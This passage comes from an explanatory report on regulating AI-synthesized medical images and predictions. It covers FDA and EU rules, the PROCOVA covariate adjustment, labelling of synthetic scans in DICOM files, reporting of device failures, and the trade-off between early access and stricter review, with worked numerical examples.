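The FDA's guidance explains what evidence reviewers expect, though it does not bind companies as law does. The best-developed part builds on V&V 40, a standard that the engineering society ASME published in 2018 for computer models of medical devices. Developers first state the question the model will help answer and its context of use, meaning exactly what the model does and what other evidence people will have. They then judge the risk from two things:

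- **Influence:** how much the decision depends on the model.
- **Consequence:** how much harm a wrong decision could do.

Regulators require stronger evidence when the risk is higher. If a synthetic CT leads to a wrong dose, the consequences are serious. The synthetic CT has the most influence when nobody takes a real X-ray image before or during treatment, and less when staff recalculate the dose on a real image at the first session. The same software can therefore need stronger evidence at one hospital than at another.

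The FDA's November 2023 final guidance on the credibility of computer models follows this approach. However, it covers models built on physics or known mechanisms, such as the flow equations in CT-FFR, and excludes models that only learn from data, so it doesn't apply to most of the synthesizers described so far.

Two drafts from January 2025 address AI directly. The first covers AI in medical devices and calls for manufacturers to describe their training and test data, report performance in subgroups and plan how they will monitor the product after sale. The second covers AI that supports decisions about drugs, and it adapts the idea of influence and consequence into a seven-step process. A company that wanted to replace amyloid PET with synthetic scans in a drug trial would rate high on both influence and consequence, since the trial's main result would come from the model. This second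 draft does not cover the use of AI to discover drugs, so it would not apply to a laboratory that uses predicted gene experiments to choose a target.

The FDA also now lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and the tests each new version must pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, those changes need no new application. BoneMRI has such a plan, and its manufacturer has already used it. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model on more data, for example, if the new version meets the existing criteria. This gets improvements to patients faster, but the criteria are based on averages, so a retrained model could meet all of them while failing on patients whom the old version handled well.

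### European law

The European Union has no direct counterpart to the 510(k) route. Its Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to show that a product is safe and performs as claimed. They may use clinical data from an equivalent device if its technical and clinical characteristics closely match those of their own. For all but the lowest-risk software, an independent organization called a notified body checks the evidence. Software falls into a higher risk class when errors in its output could cause serious harm, so a synthesizer for radiotherapy faces stricter rules than one that only helps a doctor view bone.

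The EU's AI Act adds requirements on training data quality, record keeping, human oversight and accuracy for AI in devices that need such a check. These requirements were originally due to apply to these products in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year. The act also requires developers of systems that generate images to mark the output as artificial in a form that software can read. Read literally, this covers a synthetic CT, although the act exempts systems that do not substantially alter their input.

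### Predictions that adjust real results

European regulators have accepted AI predictions in one part of drug trials, where the predictions do not stand in for any measurement. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency issued a favorable opinion on PROCOVA, a method from the company Unlearn.AI. A model trained on past patients uses data collected before treatment to predict how each person in the trial would do on the control treatment. Everyone then goes through the trial as usual, and researchers measure everyone's real outcome. The predictions serve only to correct for chance differences between the groups:

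effect = difference in real outcomes − b × difference in predicted outcomes

Each difference is the treated group's average minus the control group's, and b is a slope fitted to the trial's own data. Suppose the treated group did 3 points better, but the model had predicted from the start that its members would do 1 point better because they were healthier by chance. If b is 0.5, the corrected effect is 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 points.

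The treatment cannot influence a prediction made before it began, and random assignment makes the groups alike on average. A bad model therefore doesn't bias the result in a trial of reasonable size. Its b comes out close to zero, so it just doesn't help. A good model reduces the number of patients needed for the same precision by a share equal to the square of its correlation with the outcome. At a correlation of 0.42, which was far too weak to flag individual patients in the earlier example, a trial of 400 patients could be cut to about 330. The opinion applies to later-stage trials with a continuous outcome.

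If the company instead used predictions as the outcomes, the formula would have no real difference to start from. In the trial that used amyloid values computed from MRI, this made an effective drug look useless.

### Marks in the image file

Hospitals store scans in a format called DICOM, which keeps information about the patient and the scan alongside the image. One field marks an image as "original" or "derived". A synthetic CT should be marked "derived", but so should a real CT that someone has smoothed or resliced at a new angle, so a doctor cannot tell from this field alone that a CT is synthetic. Other fields can describe how software made the image and which scans it came from. A newer field records directly whether the content is synthetic, but it is optional.

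The other labels in the file may be misleading. BoneMRI's documents list its output as MRI images, although the values are in Hounsfield units. MRCAT exports its images so that planning software can use them as the primary images, in place of the usual CT scan. This makes the product useful, but it also means that later programs handle the file much as they would a real CT.

Exporting the scan as a picture strips out these fields, and even converting it to a research format usually drops most of them. Text printed on the image, such as "synthetic, not for diagnosis", lasts longer, but it covers part of the picture and people can crop it out. A manufacturer can use both the fields and the printed text, and a hospital can test them by exporting one image through every program it uses and checking what is left at the end.

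### Reports of failures

After a device is cleared, its manufacturer generally has 30 days under US rules to report to the FDA when it learns that the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals also have to report such deaths and injuries. In Europe, manufacturers have at most 15 days to report serious incidents, and less for deaths.

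This reporting system works best for failures that people notice, such as a pump that stops. When a synthesizer leaves out a lesion, the image looks normal, and the patient's later illness looks like the course of the disease. Suppose a product makes 100 serious errors a year, doctors discover 10, and hospitals report one in ten of those. The FDA would receive one report, so a year with no reports would be weak evidence that the product was safe.

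People discovered most of the synthesis errors described earlier, such as the false bone next to a patient's tumor, because they had a real test for comparison. As hospitals stop taking the real scan, they may discover fewer failures even if the failure rate stays the same.

### Strict rules or early access

Long reviews delay tests that patients may need. According to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification*, the first BoneMRI application took 16 months from receipt to decision, and FDA records show 14 months for MRI Planner. HeartBeam waited more than ten months. These periods include the time the companies took to answer questions, but patients wait through that time too. Someone whose palpitations stop before she reaches a clinic may have no useful recording without a synthesized ECG, and a teenager with back pain may be exposed to X-rays if a bone image from MRI isn't available.

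However, the tests behind these clearances were small, mostly measured averages, and came from the manufacturers. A wrong result can also do more harm than a missing one, because the doctor may not realize it is wrong.

Whether to require another study of a synthesized test depends on how many patients the test would help and how many its errors would harm. As an invented example, suppose 20,000 patients a year would use a new test that helps 2% of them and whose errors seriously harm 0.5%. The net benefit would be 300 patients a year, so a six-month delay for another study would forgo a net benefit to 150 patients. If the errors instead harmed 3%, the test would do net harm to 200 patients a year.

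A study of 300 patients could distinguish these cases fairly well. It would find about 1.5 serious errors on average in the first case and nine in the second. A regulator who rejected any product with five or more serious errors would reject the good one about 2% of the time and approve the bad one about 5% of the time. Whether the study is worth its cost depends on how likely a bad product is and how long it would stay in use before anyone noticed. If a bad product went unnoticed for three years, skipping the study would mean net harm to 600 people.

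Early access is therefore easier to defend when real tests continue and quickly reveal errors than when nobody will ever compare the synthesized scan with a real one. In radiotherapy, for example, the machine takes an X-ray image at the first session.
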